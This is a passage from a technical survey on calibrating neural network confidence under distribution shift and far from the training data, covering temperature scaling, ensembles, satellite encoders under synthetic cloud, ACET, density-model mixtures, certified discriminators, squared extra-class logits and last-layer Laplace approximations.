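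The equal labels penalise high confidence on the textures, which raises the fitted temperature. In the two-class example, fitting on 1,000 clean inputs gives a temperature of 1.08. Adding 100 unrelated inputs that the network classifies with 95% confidence raises it to 1.35. This lowers the ECE on the shifted data from 16.4% to 11.4% but raises it on the clean data from zero to 3.7%.

The experiments showed the same trade-off. Adding textures lowered calibration error under shift, both for networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned foundation models, but on five of the eight tasks, improvements under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar data. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often shifted inputs occur and how much harm overconfidence on them would do.

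The textures helped with medical scans as well as with ordinary photographs, so they did not need to resemble the task's images. This makes sense for temperature scaling, because the textures affect the result only through the logits the network produces for them.

### Calibrating before averaging

Combining networks in ensembles also improved calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three models and scaled either each model's logits before averaging the probabilities or the averaged prediction. Scaling before averaging generally gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling afterwards was better on familiar data.

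A likely explanation is that averaging lowers confidence when models disagree. If three calibrated two-class models each give the same class 95%, the average is also 95%. If one of them gives 95% to the other class instead, the average falls to 65%. The ensemble is then less confident than its members, and on familiar data it can become underconfident. Fitting a temperature to the averaged prediction corrects this, but it also reverses some of the drop in confidence that is useful under shift.

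Adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse on both familiar and shifted data. If averaging has already lowered the confidence enough, a higher temperature lowers it too far. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

### Satellite images under cloud

Pre-training on images from the same field as the task does not guarantee calibrated confidence when test data shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into features. Eight were pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features for four land-image datasets. They then added synthetic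 clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

The two groups of pre-trained encoders were about equally accurate and well calibrated on clean images. Under cloud, their average ECE rose as follows:

| Cloud severity | Satellite and aerial encoders | General-purpose encoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 29% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 49% | 32% |
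| 5 | 56% | 39% |

Average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. If the classifiers were overconfident in every confidence bin, their average confidence would have been about 69% at severity 3 and 65% at severity 5. Between those two levels, accuracy fell by more than half, while estimated confidence fell by only about 4 percentage points.

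Temperature scaling barely changed ECE on the shifted images. Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature on 400 clean images. At severity 3, average ECE rose from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite and aerial encoders and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the general-purpose encoders. The classifiers were already close to calibrated on clean images, so the temperature had little to correct.

Temperature scaling changed the ECE of some encoders by more than the average. At severity 3, it lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, from 59% to about 52%. It raised the ECE of Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder and the best calibrated at that severity, from 9% to about 16%. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, which would have led to a temperature below 1.

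Averaging five linear classifiers helped somewhat at severity 3 but left large errors. All five used the same fixed encoder, so their predictions could differ only because they weighted its features differently. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

When the images became cloudy, noisy or blurred, the satellite and aerial encoders' features changed less than those of the general-purpose encoders. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of the images in feature space is unchanged, the satellite and aerial encoders averaged 0.82 and the general-purpose encoders 0.61. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the linear classifier stays confident because the features don't change enough to lower its logits. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which confidence falls when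 the input-dependent part of the logits shrinks. But the evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, which also differ in architecture, size and training method. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had similarly stable features but made the fewest highly confident errors on strongly altered images.

Calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to which encoder to choose. At severity 3, Kendall's $\tau$ between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean and cloudy images was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. The best ImageNet models, by contrast, kept their lead under shift. Here, though, the encoders' clean ECEs were all between 2.0% and 6.4%, and such small differences may have little to do with how the encoders respond to cloud.

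The clouds were synthetic, and the researchers did not fine-tune the encoders, so the results may not apply to models trained end to end for one task. They do show that evaluating a model only on clean images can be incomplete. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on such Earth-observation models, and none reported a calibration metric.

### A separate temperature for each input

Clean and shifted inputs need different temperatures, so several methods try to choose a temperature for each input. One earlier approach learned to do this from several known types of shift, but it needed labelled data from each type and only worked if those types resembled the shift in deployment.

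*Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) proposed density-aware calibration, which avoids this requirement. As Roschewitz and colleagues describe it, the method measures the distance from an input's features at several layers of the network to their nearest neighbours. A large distance indicates that the input lies in a sparsely populated region, and the method adjusts the temperature accordingly. It can be combined with other corrections, including ordinary temperature scaling.

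In the two-class example, a temperature based on distance from the training data would ideally be 1.08 for clean inputs and 2.35 for shifted ones, so both would be calibrated. This works only if the distance indicates how much accuracy has fallen. A new scanner could move an image's features a long way without causing errors, and the higher temperature would then make the network underconfident. It could also cause many errors without moving the features far, and the temperature would then stay too low.

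Independent tests only partly support the method. Roschewitz and colleagues added it to several other corrections and found that it substantially improved calibration on mammograms from other scanners. It had little effect on chest X-rays, Living17 and Entity30. It worsened calibration on tissue samples from other hospitals when they combined it with two of the corrections. Engineers can't assume that it will help with a new kind of shift.

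Energy-based calibration also chooses a temperature for each input, but from the logits instead of from distances. It calculates the energy

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

which is lower when the logits are larger. The method fits one Gaussian to the energies of correctly classified inputs and another to those of misclassified and unrelated inputs. It then adjusts the temperature according to how well an input's energy fits each Gaussian.

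Energy-based calibration had achieved the best published results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, especially when combined with density-aware calibration. But it used unrelated texture photographs, and the methods it was compared with did not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary temperature scaling the same photographs, it did at least as well on natural shifts. Once they accounted for the unrelated images, they found no significant differences between the corrections. Most of the improvement from energy-based calibration under natural shift therefore seems to come from the extra images.

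Lehmann and colleagues still consider internal features promising for correcting confidence, because confidence became unreliable under the shifts they tested. But their results also suggest a problem for distance-based methods. The encoders whose features changed least tended to lose the most calibration, so the distance to familiar examples might increase least in the cases that require the largest increase in temperature.

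## Training objectives and output layers that force low confidence far away

The corrections covered so far adjust a trained network's probabilities. Other methods train the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, or change its output layer so that confidence cannot approach 100% far from the training data.

### Penalising confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues added a second term to the cross-entropy loss. It penalises high confidence on noise images $z$, which belong to none of the classes:

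$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_k \log p_k(z)\Bigr]$$

The new term is the average logarithm of the confidence. With ten classes, its minimum is $\log 0.1 = -2.30$, reached when every class has a probability of 10%. Its gradient is the negative of the cross-entropy gradient for an image labelled with the network's top class, so minimizing the term lowers the top logit and raises the others.

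Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were random pixels. The researchers blurred them all and stretched the contrast to the full range. They set $\lambda = 1$, so each training batch was half noise.

A network can learn to be uncertain about these noise images and remain confident about slightly different ones. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore applies the penalty at the worst point near each noise image:

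$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$, each pixel value can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. No formula gives the worst point, so ACET searches for it in 40 small steps that increase the confidence, clipping any change that exceeds the limit. In testing, Hein and colleagues used 200 steps.

The table gives the mean maximum confidence (MMC) of three networks trained on CIFAR-10:

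| Test images | Normal training | Noise penalty | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Both methods removed the high confidence on ordinary noise, but only ACET kept confidence low after the search. Neither increased the test error, which was 8.87% with both normal training and the noise penalty, and 8.44% with ACET.

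However, ACET made no difference to confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of objects. The AUROC for separating them from CIFAR-10 images was 85.6% with normal training and 85.2% with ACET. A network can learn to recognise noise from its lack of natural image structure, but a photograph of an unfamiliar object has that structure.

The other networks showed a similar pattern. For a digit classifier, replacing normal training with ACET reduced the MMC on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. For a network trained on house numbers, ACET reduced the MMC on classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8%. Training on noise therefore helps most when the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones.

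### Delaying the asymptotic failure

An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so its confidence still approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment to see how far out this happens:

| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence: normal | Median factor: ACET | ACET: above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.0% |
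| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-100, ACET did not change the median scaling factor, but it eliminated high confidence on scaled images that the researchers had projected back to valid pixel values. The training noise always had valid pixel values, so the penalty never acted directly on the network's output outside that range.

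Even within the valid range, a failed search for high confidence doesn't prove there is none. ACET makes confidence around unfamiliar images very flat, so the gradient can be exactly zero, leaving the search no direction to follow. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) trained an ACET network on CIFAR-10 with real photographs in place of noise. They attacked it with several search methods from many starting points, changing each pixel by at most 0.01. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers fell from 99.3% to 4.6%.

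### Mixing in density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee by combining the classifier with two density models. One, $q_{\text{in}}(x)$, estimates how common an input is among familiar data, and the other, $q_{\text{out}}(x)$, how common it is among unfamiliar data. The combined prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\, q_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\rho}{K}\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + \rho\, q_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

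where $p_{\text{net}}$ is the network's softmax output and $\rho$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. When $q_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $q_{\text{out}}$, the formula gives almost the network's own probabilities. When it is much smaller, every class gets a probability near $1/K$. The order of the classes never changes, so the mixture affects only the confidence.

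Each density model is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and every Gaussian for unfamiliar data must be wider than every one for familiar data. Suppose there is one input dimension and one Gaussian of each kind, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At distance $d$ from the centre,

$$\frac{q_{\text{in}}}{q_{\text{out}}} = 2e^{-0.375 d^2}$$

If the network is 100% confident everywhere and there are ten classes, the combined confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at $d = 2$ and 10.4% at $d = 4$. The narrower Gaussian shrinks faster, so the unfamiliar density eventually dominates.

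Meinke and Hein prove that every class's probability approaches $1/K$ as the distance to the nearest training point grows, and they calculate a distance sufficient to bring the probabilities within any chosen margin of $1/K$. The result holds in every direction and for any classifier, including a ReLU network. It is close to the guarantee that Hein and colleagues had derived for radial basis function networks and wanted for neural networks, but it comes from the density models.

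The formula also gives an upper bound on confidence throughout a ball around any input. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and calculated the largest ball around each in which confidence could not exceed 1.1 times $1/K$, or 11% for ten classes. They searched the same balls for images to which other methods gave higher confidence than to a typical familiar image. The search succeeded every time for normally trained networks, for ensembles of five, and for outlier exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that resembles the noise penalty but uses a large collection of real images.

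On CIFAR-10, the search never succeeded against an ACET network trained around real images, but it succeeded in 64.5% of cases against one trained around uniform noise. The balls differ in shape from the neighbourhoods where ACET applies its penalty and overlap little with them, so robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another.

Meinke and Hein's method had a test error of 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3% for normal training, although they describe it as working without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for normal training. The combined model also gave 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images less than 11% confidence.

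The main weakness is that a sum of Gaussians models photographs poorly. It can be used to detect inputs extremely far from all photographs, but it doesn't reliably detect photographs of unfamiliar objects. In tests with CIFAR-100 images, the combined CIFAR-10 model had an AUROC of 94.2%, slightly below the 95.3% for outlier exposure alone. The normal network had only 87.3%, probably because the other two had also trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs.

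### A certified discriminator

Meinke and colleagues replaced the density models with a second, smaller network that estimates the probability $d(x)$ that an input is familiar. The combined prediction becomes

$$p(y \mid x) = d(x)\, p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - d(x)}{K}$$

Since $p_{\text{net}}$ cannot exceed 1, the confidence is at most $\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K} d(x)$. With ten classes, an input with $d(x) = 0.2$ has a confidence of at most 28%.

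The discriminator computes $d(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$, where $g$ is a ReLU network whose last-layer weights are all negative. Far along a ray, the output of each unit feeding into that layer changes linearly with distance, and since it can't be negative, it must either stay constant or grow. If at least one output grows, $g$ falls without limit, $d$ approaches zero and the probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. If none grows, $d$ levels off and the confidence may stay higher. The researchers searched for directions where no output grows, but $d$ approached zero in all 100 directions the search produced.

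They also used interval bound propagation to get a guarantee that holds for small changes to an unfamiliar image. This method tracks lower and upper limits on each unit's value. For example, if a unit computes $2u_1 - u_2$, with $u_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $u_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on $d$, and therefore on the confidence.

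*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) had earlier applied such bounds to the classifier itself. The bounds become loose in deep networks, so the classifier had to be shallow and reached only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a separate discriminator, the classifier can have any architecture. Its accuracy was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for normal training.

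The guarantee for small changes is still weak. The researchers calculated a lower limit on the AUROC when an attacker may change every pixel of each unfamiliar image by up to 0.01. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this limit was 53.3% with images of house numbers and 46.1% with CIFAR-100 images, about what random scores would give. Attacks lowered the AUROC to 54.1% and 46.8%, so the calculated limits were nearly exact. Under attack, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell below 1% on both datasets.

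### An extra class with a quadratic logit

Another option is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on unrelated images. An ordinary extra class does not guarantee low confidence in the original classes far from the data, because the logit of one of those classes may have a steeper slope.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this by squaring the features. If $\phi_j(x)$ are the features entering the last layer, the extra class has the logit

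$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

Far along a ray, the features of a ReLU network grow linearly with the scale $a$. The original logits therefore grow at most linearly, while the extra logit grows like $a^2$ and eventually exceeds them all.

The small network with classes A and B shows the effect. Along the direction $(1, 1)$, its logit for A is $0.1h_1$, where $h_1 = 3a - 10$, and its logit for B is zero. Add an extra class with the logit $0.001(h_1^2 + h_2^2) - 5$:

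| Scale $a$ | Logit for A | Extra logit | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 35% |
| 100 | 29.0 | 79.1 | practically 0% |

The extra class overtakes A at about $a = 49$. With a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, it would not overtake A until about $a = 353$, and the network would be almost certain of A for most of the range below that.

Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class's probability can approach 1 along any ray, whatever network produces the features. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability for almost any starting input. The second proof requires the features to keep growing. Along the direction $(3, -2)$, for example, both hidden units in the small network switch off, so the extra logit stays at $-5$ and classes A and B each keep a probability of 49.8%. In another network,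 constant features could hold one original class at 99%, which the first theorem allows.

They tested the method on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six sets of unfamiliar images, two of which were ordinary noise. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that networks trained on CIFAR-10 accepted, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Every method except normal training also used 300,000 unrelated images.

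| Method | Noise × 10,000 | Average of six image sets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 27.3% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average of five training runs, with a standard error of 20 points. One run failing completely and the other four not failing at all would give the same figures. Squaring the features removed this variation between runs but made almost no difference on ordinary images.

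An extra class can also take probability away from familiar objects in damaged photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, expected calibration error rose most for the normal network, followed by the network with the ordinary extra class and then one fine-tuned for ten epochs with the squared version. It rose least with outlier exposure.

Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales each input's internal values, keeps the logits bounded without an extra class. Batch normalisation doesn't guarantee this, because it limits the logits only for the training data. As with tanh networks, bounded logits can still allow very high confidence.

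### What each guarantee leaves out

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | Noise or unrelated images, and a search at each training step | Nothing | Confidence still approaches 100% far away |
| Density mixture | Unrelated images and two density models | Probabilities approach $1/K$ in every direction | Unfamiliar photographs that the density models cannot recognise |
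| Certified discriminator | Unrelated images and a second network | Probabilities approach $1/K$ if a unit in its last hidden layer keeps growing | Unfamiliar photographs that the discriminator accepts |
| Squared extra class | Unrelated images and an added logit | No original class approaches 100% along a ray | How far away the extra class takes over |

The density mixture and the discriminator can also limit confidence near a given input, but this helps only if they already score that input as unlike the training data.

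For photographs, the choice of unrelated training images matters more than the network's behaviour at infinity, and even these images do not always help. Rashid and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10. The normal network accepted 79.2% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 80.7% for the network trained with outlier exposure, 79.4% for the one with the ordinary extra class and 80.5% for the one with the squared version. The network with the squared version had again rejected all the scaled-up noise.

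## Averaging over the last layer's weights

It is sometimes possible to limit a network's confidence far from the data without retraining it. Training settles on one value for each weight, although other values would fit the training data almost as well. Far from the data, these alternatives can give very different predictions, and averaging their predictions lowers the confidence. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argue that using a single setting of the weights is the main cause of the near-certainty that Hein and colleagues described. They prove that for two classes, averaging over the last layer's weights alone keeps the confidence from approaching 100% as an input is scaled up.

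### The last-layer Laplace approximation

With two classes, a network needs only one logit, $s = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ are the features entering the last layer and $w$ are that layer's weights. The probability of class A is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The last-layer Laplace approximation has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual. Call the trained last-layer weights $\mu$. Weight decay amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and some variance $\sigma_0^2$, the prior variance.
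2. Compute the curvature of the loss at $\mu$, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the last layer's weights move away from their trained values. Summed over the training examples, it is $H = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top$.
3. Add the curvature of the weight decay term and invert the result to get a covariance matrix, $\Sigma = (H + I/\sigma_0^2)^{-1}$.
4. Average the predicted probabilities over weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

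Inverting the curvature gives a small variance to weights that the data determine well and a large variance to weights that the data constrain little. Suppose a network has two features and gives class A a probability of 90% on each of 100 training examples, all with feature values (2, 0). The curvature for the first weight is $100 \times 0.09 \times 2^2 = 36$. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, its variance is $1/(36 + 1) \approx 0.027$. The second feature is always zero, so its weight never affects the loss. Weight decay pulls that weight to zero, and its variance stays at 1.

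### The softened logit

Since the weights are Gaussian, the logit is too, with mean $m = \mu^\top \phi$ and variance $v = \phi^\top \Sigma \phi$. The average of $\sigma(s)$ over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but $\sigma(s)$ is close to $\Phi(\lambda s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$, which gives the two curves the same slope at zero.

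Let $U$ be a standard normal variable independent of $s$. Then $\Phi(\lambda s)$ is the probability that $U \leq \lambda s$, or equivalently that $U - \lambda s \leq 0$. Averaged over $s$, the difference $U - \lambda s$ is Gaussian with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1 + \lambda^2 v$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\lambda s)] = \Phi\left(\frac{\lambda m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 v}}\right)$$

Replacing $\Phi(\lambda z)$ with $\sigma(z)$ gives an average probability of about $\sigma(z)$, with the softened logit

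$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}$$

In the example with two features, a new input with features (2, 0) has $m = 2.20$ and $v = 0.11$, so averaging lowers the trained network's confidence only from 90% to 89.6%. An input with features (2, 5) has the same mean logit but $v = 25.1$, so averaging lowers the confidence from 90% to 66%.

The formula works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$. The softened logit has the same sign as $m$, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

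### Why the confidence levels off

Far along a ray from the origin, a ReLU network's features change linearly with the scale $a$. The mean logit and its standard deviation then both grow in proportion to $a$, so the variance grows like $a^2$. Suppose the mean grows by 0.3 per unit of scale and the standard deviation by 0.5. The softened logit is

$$z = \frac{0.3a}{\sqrt{1 + \pi (0.5a)^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{0.3}{0.5\sqrt{\pi/8}} = 0.957$$

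which corresponds to a confidence of 0.72:

| Scale $a$ | Mean logit | Standard deviation | Ordinary confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| 30 | 9 | 15 | 99.99% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | practically 100% | 72.3% |

Unlike the fixed temperature in temperature scaling, the effective temperature here grows as fast as the mean logit.

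With any single setting of the weights, confidence still approaches 100%, for class A if the slope is positive and for class B if it is negative. The averaged confidence is lower because different settings give different classes. When the slopes have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, 72.6% of them are positive, so the exact average probability of class A approaches 72.6%. The approximate formula gives 72.3%.

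### The theorems and their limits

For a two-class network with any Gaussian over its last layer's weights, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that

$$\lim_{a \to \infty} \sigma(|z(ax)|) \;\leq\; \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. The bound holds because $|m|$ is at most $\lVert \mu \rVert \lVert \phi \rVert$ and $v$ is at least $\lambda_{\min} \lVert \phi \rVert^2$, so the length of the feature vector cancels out when it is large.

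However, the bound can be very close to 100%. In the example with two features, $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is 1.10 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.027, which gives 99.998%. Scaling up an input with features (2, 0) brings the confidence that high, because the training data determine the first weight well. If the features are (2, 5) instead, the confidence approaches 67%.

The confidence can also exceed its limit at finite $a$. If the mean logit in the table were $0.3a + 5$, the limit would still be 72%, but the confidence would be 97% at $a = 5$ and 75% at $a = 100$. Kristiadi and colleagues rule this out beyond some scale, but only for networks without biases. Their first preprint omitted this condition.

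A second theorem covers a Gaussian over all the network's weights. It approximates the logit as a linear function of the weights near their trained values, so its variance is $d^\top \Sigma d$, where $d$ is the logit's gradient with respect to the weights. The bound becomes

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $u$ holds the slopes of the logit with respect to the inputs in the ray's last linear region, $J$ describes how those slopes change with the weights, and $s_{\min}(J)$ is the smallest singular value of $J$. This bound can also be close to 100%, so being uncertain about more weights does not guarantee a lower limit.

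Both theorems apply only to networks with two classes, because Kristiadi and colleagues could not easily extend the analysis to more. They tested networks with more classes experimentally.

### Choosing the prior variance

Someone using the Laplace approximation on an existing network can choose the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ after training. As the variance approaches zero, confidence returns to that of the original network. Raising it lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but also on familiar ones. Held-out familiar examples are a poor guide to the right value because they contain no information about distant inputs.

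Kristiadi and colleagues therefore looked for a value that gave low cross-entropy on held-out familiar images and high entropy on images of uniform noise. Their main tests used noise of the same kind, multiplied by a constant. This gave the method an advantage over the ordinary network and temperature scaling, neither of which had used any noise.

### Results on scaled noise

The two-class tests used the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four datasets, along with 2,000 noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 100. The table gives the mean maximum confidence (MMC) on familiar images and on noise, and the AUROC for separating the two after averaging.

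| Training data | Ordinary: familiar | Ordinary: noise | Averaged: familiar | Averaged: noise | Averaged: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% | 99.5% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% | 93.6% |

Averaging brought confidence on noise close to the ideal 50% in three of the four cases, but it also reduced confidence on familiar images by about 19 to 28 points. Accuracy did not fall, because averaging leaves the predicted classes unchanged. A network that only has to distinguish two digits is rarely wrong on such images, so 79.4% confidence is probably much too low.

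The covariance matrix grows with the number of classes. With the 2,048 features of a 152-layer ResNet, it has 2,048 rows for two classes, but would have about two million rows and four trillion entries for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Kristiadi and colleagues approximated it with two smaller matrices, called Kronecker factors, one for the features and one for the classes. They had no formula for the softened logit, so they drew random logits from the resulting Gaussian and averaged their softmax probabilities.

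They tested this on the full datasets, with noise multiplied by 2,000, and compared it with a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all the layers:

| Training data | Ordinary: MMC | Last layer: MMC | Last layer: AUROC | All layers: MMC | All layers: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 9.6% | 55.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 100.0% | 61.8% | 87.6% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 99.6% | 62.4% | 94.0% |
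| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 99.9% | 37.1% | 84.2% |

The last-layer version did best on three datasets but failed on MNIST, where it still classified the noise with near-certainty. Nearly all the sampled last layers must have favoured the same class, so averaging them changed little. Kristiadi and colleagues overlook this failure when they say that all their Bayesian methods perform well on distant inputs.

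Another method, deep kernel learning, replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process and trains it together with the features. It worked on MNIST, with an MMC of 58.6% on noise and an AUROC of 99.7%, but was less reliable elsewhere. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 images from house numbers was 63.1%, compared with 80.4% for the last-layer Laplace approximation. It also requires retraining the network.

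### Results on ordinary images and running time

The researchers acknowledge that noise multiplied by 2,000 is no longer a valid image, but they consider the test relevant to problems whose inputs have no maximum. On real images from other datasets, the last-layer approximation improved AUROC by only 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, MMC fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. Most of the drop in confidence therefore did little to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

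The last-layer version takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, fitting the Gaussian took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network. The Kronecker-factored version over all the layers took 78 seconds to fit and 151 seconds to predict.

Engineers can also combine the Laplace approximation with training on noise, as in ACET, or on unrelated images, as in outlier exposure. Kristiadi and colleagues applied the approximation to networks trained in these ways, and report very good detection of ordinary unfamiliar images and high uncertainty far from the data.

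### Making the variance grow faster

A confidence of 72% is much better than 100%, but it is still too high for an input that gives no evidence for either class. A system that accepts answers above 70% would still accept this one. The confidence falls to 50% only if the standard deviation of the logit grows faster than its mean.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieve this by adding infinitely many ReLU features. Take one input dimension and place units $\max(0, x - c)$ at closely spaced points $c$ from zero upwards. Give them independent random weights with mean zero and a total variance of $\tau^2$ per unit of length. The variance of their summed output at $x$ is then

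$$\tau^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2 \, dc = \frac{\tau^2 x^3}{3}$$

With finitely many units, an input eventually passes the last one, after which each unit's contribution to the variance grows like $x^2$. With infinitely many, the input keeps passing new units, and their contributions make the total variance grow like $x^3$.

The researchers add a matching set of units for negative $x$ and average the variances over the input dimensions. Nobody has to build or train these units. To make a prediction, the researchers draw logits from the existing Gaussian and add independent noise with this average variance to each logit. The noise has mean zero, so it leaves the mean logits unchanged. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where the researchers centre the training data.

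Adding a variance of $0.01a^3$ to the earlier example barely changes the confidence at $a = 1$ but lowers it from 71% to 69% at $a = 10$ and from 72% to 61% at $a = 100$. At $a = 1{,}000$ it is 54%. The softened logit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{a}$, so the confidence approaches 50% slowly.

Under the same approximations as before, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class's probability approaches $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$ and any nonzero input. In their experiments, the last-layer approximation was again furthest from the ideal on MNIST, and the extension corrected this.

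Since the extra variance grows slowly near the data, it has little effect on ordinary unfamiliar images. The researchers therefore also applied it to the values in the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may be further from the training images than it is in pixels. They tuned the amount of variance in each layer, using either familiar validation images alone or those images plus smoothed noise. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

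| Training data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | Extension, tuned without noise | Extension, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
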